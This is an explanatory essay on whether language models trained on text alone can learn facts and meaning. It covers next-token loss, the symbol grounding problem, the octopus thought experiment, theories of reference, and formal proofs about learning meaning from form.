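# What language models can and cannot learn from text alone

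## What a text-trained model receives

A language model is a computer program that estimates which word is likely to come next in a text, given the words before it. Large language models can answer questions, write software and hold conversations, and most of what they can do comes from training on an enormous collection of writing, called the corpus. A text-only model is trained only on text, without images, sound, sensor readings or the results of its own actions. It receives information about the world only through sentences that some people wrote and others collected. People have long disputed how much a learner can find out about the world this way, and the answer depends a good deal on what the training does.

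### Tokens and the loss

Before training, developers split the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Most English words stay whole because English makes up so much of the training text. Words in other languages can be split more often. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) gives the example of the German title of one of Einstein's papers, whose twelve words become 27 tokens. For each position in a text, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the vocabulary size of Meta's Llama 3 as 128,000 tokens.

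Take the words "So long and thanks for". In an illustration by Jurafsky and Martin, the model gives a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The text in the corpus has one actual continuation, and the loss at that position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the next token is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. Had it been "that", the loss would have been 2.53. One step further on, after "So long and thanks for all", the model gives 0.77 to "the". If "the" is indeed what follows, the loss there is 0.26, and the average over the two tokens is 0.54. For a text of n tokens:

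loss = −(1/n) × the sum of log p(token | all earlier tokens)

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside its neural network, in small steps that lower this average across the corpus. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens.

The formula does not measure whether the text is true. In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) explains that a model of unlimited flexibility would give each token a probability equal to the share of times it followed the context in the corpus. Suppose "the bridge opened in" occurs a hundred times, followed by 1931 sixty times and by 1932 forty times. The model would get the lowest loss by giving the two years probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, whichever year the bridge opened.

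Real models sometimes match these frequencies. Izzo compared Pythia, a family of research models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, with counts from the corpus they were trained on. The sample included short and long, rare and common contexts. The predicted probabilities matched the counts almost perfectly on a fifth of the sample and differed more on the rest, in some cases completely. Counting alone would be of little use anyway, since it gives no prediction for a sentence that isn't in the corpus, while a network can give one by carrying over patterns from sentences that are.

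### Weights and prompts

Developers call this first and largest stage pretraining. Jurafsky and Martin compare it to a game that the mathematician Claude Shannon devised around 1950, in which a player guesses a hidden text piece by piece and hears the right answer after each mistake. Knowing a lot besides grammar helps with guessing. A model that completes "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by" with "flowers" has learned what kind of thing roses, dahlias, and peonies are. A model can also learn to associate professors with men, and so continue "The professor said that" with "he", because its corpus usually did.

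Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer requests. When a user asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a similar request about the theory of gravity. In post-training, developers address this by training the model on example answers, then on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better, then on tasks such as mathematics problems where a program can check the result. The answer marked as better can still be poor. In one pair that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, the preferred answer contains the false claim that Americans call all processed food in bottles "smoothies".

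All of these stages change the weights, so facts learned in them can affect answers in any later conversation. A prompt, which is the text a user types together with any instructions the operator has put before it, does not change the weights. The model can use facts from the prompt in its answers, but only until the conversation ends.

### Two worlds with one corpus

The weights depend only on the data, the training procedure and chance. Chance enters through the random initial weights and the shuffled order of the data. If two worlds would have produced the same data, the same procedure with the same random draws would produce identical weights in both. If the draws were made afresh, the resulting models could differ, but the distribution of possible models would be the same in both worlds.

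Chance plays a role, but it seems to shrink as models get larger. Izzo used models that other researchers had trained repeatedly on one corpus, varying only the order of the data and the starting weights. Runs of the smallest model, with 70 million weights, differed more from each other, on average, than from the corpus frequencies. For the two largest models in the comparison, the difference from the corpus frequencies was greater.

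The observation is true only if "data" covers everything supplied in training, including the ratings people give to answers in post-training. Those people perceive the world directly, so a fact that appears in no document can still change the data by changing their ratings.

Two worlds can differ and still produce exactly the same text. Suppose a woman who lives alone paints the inside of a cupboard with leftover paint, green in one world and blue in the other. She tells nobody, takes no photograph, and paints over it in white a year later. Every web page, book, receipt and rating is the same in both worlds, and so is every model that anyone trains. Suppose such a model, when asked for the colour of the first coat, answers "green" with probability g and "blue" with probability b. Its chance of being right is g in the first world and b in the second. Since g and b cannot add up to more than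 1, its average over the two worlds cannot exceed one half. A larger network or longer training does not change this limit. If the woman types the colour into the prompt, the model's answers will differ between the worlds, but its weights will still be the same.

In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) use the data-processing inequality, a general rule in information theory, to mean that processing cannot create information about an outside variable beyond what the inputs already contain. They allow for fixed background information alongside a learner's observations, which matters here because engineers build some knowledge into the design of the training.

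In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly, treating text as a lossy projection of the state of the world. Because different states can give rise to similar sentences, they argue, recovering the state from text alone is "fundamentally under-determined", and more data may not fix this without further assumptions. This is plainly right for the cupboard, but we can't tell from their argument how many other facts are like it. Producing similar sentences is also a much weaker condition than producing an identical corpus, since a million more sentences may distinguish two states that one sentence does not.

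### What people get besides text

The woman's neighbour, who never saw inside the cupboard, is as badly placed as the model, and so is any historian. A person's beliefs also depend only on their experiences, what they were born with and chance, so two worlds that give a person the same experiences produce the same beliefs. The two-worlds observation therefore applies to every learner and cannot by itself show that text-trained models have a special problem. Showing that would require identifying something that people ordinarily get and text leaves out.

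The cupboard is also an unusual case, because most facts affect what people write even when nobody states them. If dropped cups floated, recipes, insurance claims, novels and building codes would all read differently, though hardly any of them states that cups fall. *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) makes a version of this point mathematically, treating each sentence in a corpus as a sample from a process shaped by what people see and do, none of which appears in the corpus. That is a good reason to expect traces of unwritten experience in text, but it doesn't establish that a model can recover that experience from the traces.

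People also learn a lot from text. Jurafsky and Martin cite estimates that English-speaking children in America must learn seven to ten words a day to reach an adult vocabulary, and children seem to pick up most of these words as a by-product of reading. At some ages, their vocabulary grows faster than they encounter new words, which suggests that each sentence also sharpens their understanding of words it does not contain. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021), a defence of language models against their critics, argues that learning from language is itself learning about our world, because people store their experience in language. It concedes that a model trained this way could not recognise a real bear or act on an instruction.

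Unlike the model, the neighbour could knock and ask to look, at least for that first year. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) lists the routes by which facts constrain what people believe: perception, testimony and records, consistency with other beliefs, measurement, intervention, checking, and the practical consequences of being wrong. People have these routes together, and they correct one another. In Reynolds's example, the word "fever" stays useful because feeling hot, thermometer readings, calibration standards and revised estimates of normal body temperature have adjusted each other over a long time.

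A text-only model inherits the results, such as a medical literature with the old errors already removed. This is very valuable, but the model can't take measurements itself. Reynolds adds that the quality of what a model inherits depends on the practice that produced it, since dense propaganda can leave traces in a corpus as durable as those of careful measurement. In the earlier example, the bridge could have opened in 1930 even though the texts say 1931, if enough people had an interest in writing the later date.

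A text-trained model seems to differ from a person in that it cannot check what it reads against the world, and it does not receive what people learn by looking at and handling things but do not write down. How much this matters will depend on the kind of fact.

### Three different complaints

People who object that a model "only has text" may mean any of three things, and evidence about one is often irrelevant to the others.

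One complaint is that text lacks meaning. On this view, written words are form, an observable string, and no amount of form is enough to learn what the words are about. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued this in 2020 with an imagined octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages. In *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, Cheng and Cotterell (2026) focus on what speakers intend. They borrow Wittgenstein's example of a builder who shouts "Slab!" and means that someone should bring him one. The rest of his meaning comes from the context of the building site. The strongest version of this complaint would hold even if people had written down every fact.

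Others accept that text carries meaning but object that it is incomplete. It leaves out things people don't write down, pages that were never collected or were filtered out, and events after collection ended. Text can be more or less incomplete, and researchers can test this fact by fact.

According to Jurafsky and Martin, authors in the United States and other rich countries wrote a disproportionate share of the training data, which skews what models produce towards those authors' topics and perspectives. A corpus could contain every fact and every opinion and still have this fault, because the loss is an average over tokens, so people who write more count for more. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) treats a text as the product of a speaker with certain beliefs about the world. The training data doesn't include those beliefs, so a model fits a weighted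 sum over all the belief states that speakers might have. The weights reflect who wrote, how much they wrote, and what was collected, and need not match the number of people who hold each belief.

If a text-only model correctly predicts where a dropped cup will end up, that is evidence against the claim that text is incomplete, at least for cups. Someone persuaded by the octopus thought experiment will reply that the model has only predicted words. Adding a large archive of Yoruba newspapers to the training data would fill gaps and shift the balance of perspectives, but it would not affect the argument about meaning.

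### Training on more than text

Cheng and Cotterell note that the most capable models no longer learn from text alone, and developers' own documents from 2026 support this. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists web documents, code, images, audio and video in the pretraining data for its Gemma 4 models, followed by instruction data, reinforcement learning data and human preferences. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026) describes a similar mix for a video-making model. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 is less specific about formats. It mentions public web material, public and private datasets, synthetic data from other models, and paid workers who choose between answers. It also reports tests whose questions include images.

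Feedback from tasks matters as much as the pictures. When developers train a model against a proof checker or a set of software tests, wrong answers fail and the weights change as a result. If a piece of code ran differently, training would then produce a different model, even if nobody had ever written about that code. Reynolds accepts this as real correction, but only while the checker is running and only for what it covers. Afterwards the weights are fixed again, and even a model that learned arithmetic this way cannot check whether today's figure is right unless a live source, such as a search or a sensor, supplies it.

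The text-only model is therefore a limiting case. It is worth studying because text is still a large part of what these systems train on, and because studying it shows what the other sources need to add. Models trained on those other sources depend just as much on the data they are given. Somebody chose the photographs and wrote the tests, and synthetic text from another model adds nothing about the outside world that was missing from that model's own inputs. A photograph of the cupboard, taken in time and included in the training data, could distinguish the green world from the blue one. Nobody took one, so a model trained on every existing image would be the same in both worlds.

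## Whether word patterns can carry meaning

A photograph of the cupboard would have supplied a missing fact. Some philosophers and linguists think that a learner with only text lacks something more basic than facts, because it cannot find out what any of the words are about. Their argument is older than language models.

### The dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary whose definitions are all in Chinese, so each entry leads only to more characters. He thought this would be difficult for an adult, though code-breakers have managed something like it with ancient scripts, helped by a first language, experience of the world and guesses about what the writers probably had to say. He thought it would be impossible for someone with no first language, and added in a footnote that all of Chinese literature would be no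 more use to them than the dictionary. A text-only model is in much the same position as that learner.

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols can mean something to the system that uses them, and not only to the people who read its output. Harnad had in mind the AI programs of his day, which rearranged symbols by explicit rules based only on their shapes. He proposed starting from the senses. A system would first keep copies of what reaches its eyes, so that it could tell one horse from another. It would then learn which features separate horses from mules and donkeys, and call anything with those features a "horse". Once it had learned "stripes" in the same way, it could learn "zebra" from the definition "a horse with stripes", and recognise a zebra without having seen one before. Under Harnad's theory, people could therefore learn most of their vocabulary from text,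 as long as they learned some words through their senses.

Harnad expected a neural network to learn the features, and he counted freedom from the grounding problem among the strengths of such networks. That doesn't help a language model much, because although it is a neural network, its input consists of tokens, which resemble what they stand for no more than Chinese characters do. Harnad also limited the problem to theories of the human mind. He wrote that if ungrounded symbols do everything an engineer wants, there is no reason to demand that they have meaning of their own, although he suspected that grounding would improve performance in robotics and machine vision.

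### The octopus

Thirty years later, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the problem to language models. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They define meaning as a relation:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions in a language, and I is the set of communicative intents, the things a speaker may want to get across. M contains every pair (e, i) in which a speaker can use e to convey i, and understanding e means working out i. An intent is about something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. A second relation, C, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning, the part that stays the same in every context. Listeners combine the conventional meaning with what they know about the speaker and the situation. For example, when a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to work out that the photographer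 wants a hand inside the coat.

A text-only model receives many examples of linguistic expressions but none of the communicative intents behind them. Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn the relation between the two, which they call meaning. They conclude that it cannot learn the conventional meanings of expressions either, since these also connect language to things outside it.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is extremely good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It manages small talk, because those replies only need to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed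 instructions and asks what B thinks. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, and could not build the catapult. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to send in response to messages about ropes and nails. A may be satisfied with this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. Bender and Koller say O would fail to help her.

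Bender and Koller also give two plainer examples. In one, developers train a model on all the Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, and then ask it to execute a program. In the other, they train a model on English text and photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and then ask it how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that these tests are unfair, and say their point is that the data leaves out what the model would need.

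### What happened to the prediction

Bender and Koller use the story to claim that meaning cannot, in principle, be learned from form alone, and to predict that a learner with only form will eventually show that it doesn't understand. They connect the claim to the prediction by arguing that people constantly have new things to say, so the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply.

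They tested the prediction on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. For the prompt about the bear and the sticks, one completion was to punch the bear with one stick and run to the store, and another was to place the sticks over one's head. They also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It gave seven, six, ten, five and, once, no number. They wrote that this problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond "any pure LM".

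The part about arithmetic was wrong. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes GPT-3 and Google's PaLM as models trained exclusively on text, and lists simple mathematics, simple programs and commonsense questions among the things they could handle. Current chatbots also answer the bear question with ordinary wilderness advice. Arithmetic is the better test, because no corpus contains every sum, while plenty of web pages explain what to do about bears. The mistake seems to be in the step about memorising. A network that has learned a procedure for addition doesn't need a list of sums, whether or not it understands numbers.

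The best systems of 2026 are poor evidence on the claim of principle, because post-training and images have given them more than form. Bender and Koller exempted such systems from the start. They accepted that a model might learn something about meaning from photographs with text, from reading-comprehension exercises, or even from the unit tests in a code collection, which state what output a program should give for a certain input. (In the last case, they said, a developer would have to equip the model to recognise the tests for what they are.)

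It is also hard to think of any performance in text that would count against the principle. Bender and Koller considered a hypothetical system that was trained on separate collections of text in two languages and learned to translate as well as one trained on matched translations. They granted that this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but suggested that accurate translation may not require understanding. This reply is consistent, but anyone who gives it each time a model succeeds is no longer predicting what models can do.

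In *The Singleton Fallacy*, Magnus Sahlgren and Fredrik Carlsson imagine that the octopus had instead tapped a transatlantic internet cable and read all the text on the web for twenty years. They ask whether it would be so unrealistic to expect a fairly creative answer about sticks and bears. Bender and Koller had already replied that the amount of form makes no difference to their principle. But it makes a large difference to the thought experiment, because much of the original octopus's trouble with the bear comes from having read only the correspondence of two people.

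Sahlgren and Carlsson also object to defining understanding as recovering intents. By that definition, a scripted program that books restaurant tables, and sorts each reply into one of a few preset intents, understands more than a language model that reads nearly as well as a person. They think this is absurd, and that "understanding" refers to several abilities. If someone carrying a heavy load calls out "door!" and a bystander answers "yes, it is," the bystander knows what the word refers to but has missed the request. Their view seems right, so "does the model understand?" is a bad question unless we say which ability we mean.

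### Meaning as a role among other concepts

Bender and Koller assume that meaning must link words to something that isn't language. Supporters of conceptual-role semantics at least partly reject this, because they think a concept gets much of its meaning from its connections to other concepts. Someone who has never seen a chessboard still has most of the concept of checkmate if they know that it ends the game and that it requires an attack on a king that cannot escape. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied this view to language models in 2022. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) summarises their argument as the claim that a system's states get their meaning from their relations to each other, and that a model can pick up important parts of that meaning from text. If so, the circular dictionary definitions that trapped Harnad's learner are part of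 what gives the words their meaning.

The role theory explains some things better than the theory that a word simply means the objects it applies to. Lake and Murphy (2020), in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, point out that the dogs alive today are probably all different animals from those of thirty years ago, yet "dog" has not changed its meaning. A conceptual role also doesn't have to be as shallow as a list of which words occur side by side. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, use the name "String Statistics Strawman" for the mistaken idea that language models can't be linguistically competent because they learn statistics from strings, as their much simpler predecessors did.

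However, a word's role does not fully determine what it refers to. Suppose a universe were an exact mirror image of ours, down to its physics. Its inhabitants would write the same sentences as we do, so, as with the green and blue cupboards, the same training would produce the same model. The word "left" would have the same role in both universes but refer to opposite sides. The model would answer written questions about left and right equally well in both, but if someone attached a camera to it, they would still have to show it which side was which.

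According to Xie and Alanwar, Anders Søgaard argues that reference can probably be learned from raw text, because patterns in how words occur together are stable across languages and across other kinds of data. A learner could then match the relations among words to the relations among things. The mirror example shows that this can't work for every word, but few concepts have a perfect mirror partner. Researchers have started to test how well the matching works for the rest, using colours and directions.

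### Reference through a word's history

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) takes a different approach based on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. This approach doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

Mandelkern and Linzen's main example is Luke, a logic student who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads a single sentence: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this. When Luke repeats it in a text message, he says something false about Peano, even though he has never met Peano and his one substantive belief about him is true of someone else. If ants traced the same sentence in the sand, they would not be saying anything about anyone. They argue that Luke's sentence, unlike the ants', is about Peano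 because Luke got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.

The training text of a language model consists of words with this kind of history. So a model's lack of experience is no more reason to deny that its words refer than Luke's is. The answer depends on whether the model belongs to the speech community, which Mandelkern and Linzen leave undecided. Membership may require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do, but they warn against holding models to a higher standard than small children, who can refer to things without a clear idea of a speech community.

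This is less of a reply to Bender and Koller than it looks because, as Mandelkern and Linzen note, the octopus argument is about whether a model can *learn* the connection between words and things, while their own argument is about whether the connection exists. Another of their examples shows how different these questions are. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the rivers contain a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before the discovery of chemistry, Earth and Twin Earth could have had the same libraries, word for word. Models trained on them would also have been the same, but "water" would have referred to H₂O in one model's output and to XYZ in the other's. So this kind of reference makes no difference to any answer a model gives.

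In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argue that even an n-gram model, a program that continues text by looking up short runs of words in its data, can produce words with borrowed meaning, because it copies them from meaningful text. They find it harder to say this about a program that draws single words at random, and compare its sentences to shapes that the wind makes in sand.

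Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history alone does not determine what it refers to. Saul Kripke, whose theory of names Mandelkern and Linzen rely on, thought that people who pick up a name must also intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Moreover, every sample of water that played a part in the history of the word "water" also contained oxygen, so the history can explain why "water" doesn't refer to XYZ but not why it doesn't refer to oxygen. Ostertag adds that deferring to chemists doesn't help, because chemists use the word differently in different contexts.

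The oxygen objection looks sound, but it applies to people's words as much as to a model's. Something besides history has to narrow down what "water" refers to. If it is the way people use the word (they say they drink water and wash in it, but don't say this of oxygen), text contains many examples of that use. If it is an intention, whether a model's "water" refers to water depends on whether models have intentions.

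Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, accept the argument for names such as "Peano" but doubt that it applies to many other words. Words like "democracy" and "love" don't trace back to an object. "Here" and "us" depend on where the speaker is and whom the speaker has in mind, and a model isn't in a place that would make "here" refer correctly. In their view, people refer to things by using words to activate concepts, and the words themselves don't refer.

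They have a practical worry about denying reference altogether, though. If "Peano" in a model's biography of Peano refers to nobody, it becomes hard to say that the biography is false. One solution Baggio and Murphy consider is to count the character a model plays in conversation, rather than the model itself, as a member of the community. They take it as obvious that models cannot form intentions, but Mandelkern and Linzen leave that question open, so the exchange settles little beyond which words the historical argument applies to.

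### Reference through training

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training itself can connect a model to the world. They distinguish five things that people call grounding: reference to things in the world, links to sensory or motor states, relations to other words, agreement between speakers, and links to a body of knowledge. They argue that only the first answers Harnad's question. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees on this point but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

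According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, an internal state of a model refers to something if it carries information about that thing, possibly through a long chain of causes, and if training selected the state because it carried that information. States learned from text can meet the first condition because the people who wrote the text live in the world. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on post-training. When developers train a model to give more accurate answers, its success depends on facts about the world, and training keeps the states that carry the relevant information. They suggest more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough. For example, a model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop internal states that encode the position on the board, because this helps it predict the next move.

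The argument from post-training depends on what the training rewards. In the textbook example about smoothies, the preferred answer contained a falsehood, and training on such pairs selects for whatever pleases the rater. The argument is stronger for tasks with checkable results. In both cases, it doesn't contradict Bender and Koller, who were writing about systems trained only to predict strings. The board-game argument does contradict them, but Coelho Mollo and Millière are less confident in it than in the argument from post-training.

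A reader who commented on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary also objected that engineers tune industrial controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour, and that it is not obvious how a language model differs. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept much of this, since they say explicitly that a state can have content in a system that has no mind and understands nothing.

Their account also implies that cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's words to refer to things. A model that receives images may represent only patterns of pixels, and connecting a language model to a robot does not change what its words refer to. They see more promise in recent robot models whose training combines vision, action and success at tasks.

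### The case for experience

According to Xie and Alanwar, Yonatan Bisk and colleagues argued in 2020 that utterances get their meaning from shared experience of the world. They thought, for example, that nobody could fully learn about painting from words. Sahlgren and Carlsson doubt this, since people put so much of their experience into writing.

Lake and Murphy give a more detailed version. For them, a word points to a concept, and the concept is connected to perception and action. Marjorie says that she can't come to a reception because of Fred, and explains that Fred is her dog. Her listener then fills in that dogs need food, walks and company. Lake and Murphy list five things that a theory of word meaning has to explain:

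- describing a scene that is in front of you
- choosing words to suit your own goals
- responding to instructions
- understanding new combinations, such as "apartment dog"
- changing your beliefs because of what someone tells you

Lake and Murphy judged that the models of 2020 were good at predicting which words people find similar but fell short on all five. Today's chatbots easily explain Fred and "apartment dog", and follow instructions that they can carry out in text. They can use a new fact from a prompt, though this makes no lasting change to their weights. A model still needs a camera to describe the dinner table, and whether it has goals of its own is disputed. But Lake and Murphy were asking whether models represent words as people do. They said that many useful applications don't require models to do so, which means good performance alone doesn't answer their question.

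The evidence from children is weaker than it first appears. Bender and Koller cite studies in which Dutch children who watched German television did not learn German, and in which babies from English-speaking homes learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds by listening to a live speaker but not to television or radio. The children who watched television had pictures but no one to interact with, which fits Bisk's emphasis on shared experience better than Harnad's emphasis on the senses. Children also have far less language to learn from than large language models do. By Xie and Alanwar's figures, a person has taken in 30 million to 400 million words by age 20, a thousand to a hundred thousand times fewer than a large language model.

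If meaning consisted only of private experience, people would also have trouble agreeing with each other. Xie and Alanwar cite a study that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings for common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, who mostly assumed that everyone else shared theirs. People can hold conversations using these words despite the differences.

The philosopher David Chalmers has questioned whether thought needs the senses, and Reynolds describes his 2023 position as separating thought from sensory grounding. A thought experiment by Mandelkern and Linzen helps test this idea. Izzy has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth, and his only contact with the world is a screen of text that responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would say that Izzy is thinking, and that he is talking about the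 chamber. But Izzy has a human brain, shaped by evolution in a world of objects, and apparently a strong wish to leave. His case suggests that people can think about apples without ever having touched one, but it doesn't show whether something without a brain or wishes could. Mandelkern and Linzen also assume that Izzy learns the language, which Harnad thought impossible.

### Which disagreements are about the word

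Several of these disputes would continue unchanged even if everyone knew exactly how a text-only model would answer every possible prompt. People could still disagree about whether meaning is an intent, a role or a reference, whether a word's history is enough for it to refer, and whether only people refer. These questions matter for theories of the mind and for what we mean when we call a model's statement false. But higher test scores have no bearing on them, so someone who changes sides because of a new model is probably answering a different question.

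The predictions about the octopus and about arithmetic were claims about what a model can do. So are claims about whether a model can trace the execution of a program it has never seen, and about how many labelled pictures it needs to match its words to objects. On these questions, the sceptics of 2020 set the limits of text too low. But they were right that some tasks need a link that text doesn't supply, like the one the camera provides in the mirror universe.

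Researchers can use experiments to look for intentions in a language model if having an intention means steering a conversation towards some result. But if it requires consciousness, one of the possibilities that Mandelkern and Linzen mention, transcripts can't show whether a model has intentions.

Even if we knew whether a model's words carry meaning, we would not know how far to trust its answers. Reynolds's example is the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead", which has the same meaning and truth conditions whether it comes from a calibrated instrument or from a text-only model trained on many laboratory reports. Someone can check the instrument's calibration and find the error, but the model may have produced the number because similar numbers usually appear in such reports.

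## Mathematical limits on recovering meaning from text

Bender and Koller used a definition of meaning and a thought experiment to argue that form alone cannot teach meaning. Other researchers have looked for mathematical proofs. A proof needs exact assumptions about what the learner receives and what counts as success, so each result applies to language models only as far as its assumptions do.

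### Asking whether two expressions are equal

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, start from computer code. Programmers often write assertions, lines that stop a program unless two expressions have the same value. They usually expect their assertions to hold, so a large collection of code contains indirect evidence about what its expressions mean. Merrill and colleagues give an imaginary learner much more evidence. It can pick any two expressions and any surrounding text, and find out whether the expressions have the same value there. It can make any finite number of these comparisons, but it never sees the values themselves.

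The learner has to turn each expression into a stored representation. A second program, which can't make queries, then uses the representations to decide whether two expressions are equal in a given context. The learner succeeds if the second program is always right.

If an expression in a language has the same value wherever it occurs, a learner that can query whether two expressions are equal can represent each one so that a second program can tell which have the same value. The proof gives a procedure for doing this. To represent 2+6, the learner goes through all possible strings of symbols in a fixed order, shortest first, and queries whether each one equals 2+6. It stores the position of the first match. The search always ends, because it would eventually reach "2+6" itself, but here it ends earlier, at "8", as does the search for 5+3. Two expressions get the same position exactly when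 they have the same value, so the second program only has to compare positions. The learner finds out which expressions are interchangeable, but not what an 8 is.

### Where the questions run out

In most languages, the value of an expression can change with context. For example, a variable called x can be 2 in one program and 7 in another. Merrill and colleagues construct a class of languages in which this context dependence prevents a learner from recovering meaning from text.

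Every program in these languages checks whether a number n is less than M, then prints either the result or the word "True". The program contains n but not M. M is fixed within each language and can be any whole number or infinity, and the learner isn't told its value. For a given n, the second program has to decide whether the result of the check equals "True".

Suppose M is infinite, and the learner asks about n = 3, 50 and 1,000. Each answer is that the two are equal. The learner then stops and stores its representations. If M had been 1,001, the answers and the representations would have been the same. At n = 2,000, however, the check is true if M is infinite and false if M is 1,001. The second program has the same information in both cases, so it gives the same answer and is wrong in one of them. Asking more questions doesn't help, because M could always be one more than the largest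 n the learner tried.

The proof requires that M can be infinite. Otherwise, the learner could try 0, 1, 2 and so on until the answer changed, and it would always stop eventually. Merrill and colleagues also note that if n has a known maximum, a learner can find M quickly by halving the range with each question, which takes about twenty questions for numbers up to a million. Shifting values alone therefore don't make a language unlearnable. The learner fails because there are infinitely many candidate languages, and no finite set of answers can rule out all the wrong ones.

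A person who could ask only the same questions would do no better. Running the programs wouldn't help either, since running one with n = 50 gives the same information as asking about 50. The theorem would therefore be a poor argument for giving models cameras or compilers, unless these revealed M. The standard of success is also very strict. A learner that assumed M was infinite would be right for every n below M, which might include every n that anyone ever uses. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect these to be harder than code.

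An appendix to their paper comes closer to a real corpus, which has many authors with different beliefs. The learner asks about two sentences and is told "yes" if at least one author would give them the same truth value. Suppose there are two authors. The first believes neither sentence, and the second believes either neither or only the second sentence. The first author makes the answer "yes" in both cases, so the learner can't find out whether anyone believes the second sentence, even with unlimited questions. A real corpus is more informative because it also contains evidence of how many authors give the sentences the same truth value.

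### Training a network on equations

Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, tried something similar with real networks. They generated logical formulas from the symbols T (true), F (false), "and", "or" and "not". They then trained a network with 87 million weights, built like the smallest GPT-2, on 819.2 million true equations between formulas. T and F never stood alone on one side of an equation, so the data never directly stated that a formula was true.

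Wu and colleagues then trained a small classifier to predict from the network's internal states whether two new formulas were equal. It was right 98.8% of the time. In a second version of the language, a "not T" in one part of a formula could reverse the meaning of T in another part. Accuracy fell to 79.9%, still far better than the 50% expected from guessing.

The first result depended on the training set also containing b = a, a = a and b = b for each equation a = b. Without these additions, the classifier did no better than chance. Ordinary text has no such guarantee, since people rarely write that a thing is itself. Wu and colleagues present their result as a reply to Bender and Koller's claim about arithmetic. It is a good reply to the claim that predicting strings can't teach a network to evaluate expressions, but the equations resemble the unit tests that Bender and Koller had already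 exempted.

The value of an English expression can also shift with its context. "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero" can be true while "Lois Lane believes Clark Kent is a hero" is false, even though both names refer to the same man. Wu and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 and BERT represented this difference, using pairs such as "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space". After they blocked a shortcut based on the verb, their classifiers performed at chance on both models. Both models date from before 2020, so this is weak evidence about current ones.

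### Reading entailment from probabilities

More encouragingly, *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* proves that, under certain assumptions about speakers, entailment between sentences can be recovered from the probabilities of texts alone. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true. For example, "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat", but not the other way round.

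In the simplest version, speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Then x entails y exactly when

p(x, then y) = p(x, then x again)

Suppose a language has three sentences: "John has no cats", "John has a cat" and "John has two cats". A third of speakers believe he has none, a third believe he has one, and a third believe he has two. Each speaker says two sentences. Only the last group says "John has two cats". They have two sentences to choose from each time, so a quarter of them say "John has two cats" and then "John has a cat", and another quarter say "John has two cats" twice. Each sequence therefore has a probability of 1/12, and the test correctly finds that "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat".

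In the other direction, "John has a cat" followed by "John has two cats" also has a probability of 1/12. But "John has a cat" said twice has a probability of 5/12, because speakers who believe John has only one cat have nothing else to say. The probabilities differ, so "John has a cat" does not entail "John has two cats". In general, a difference can only come from speakers who believe x and not y, and there are no such speakers if x entails y.

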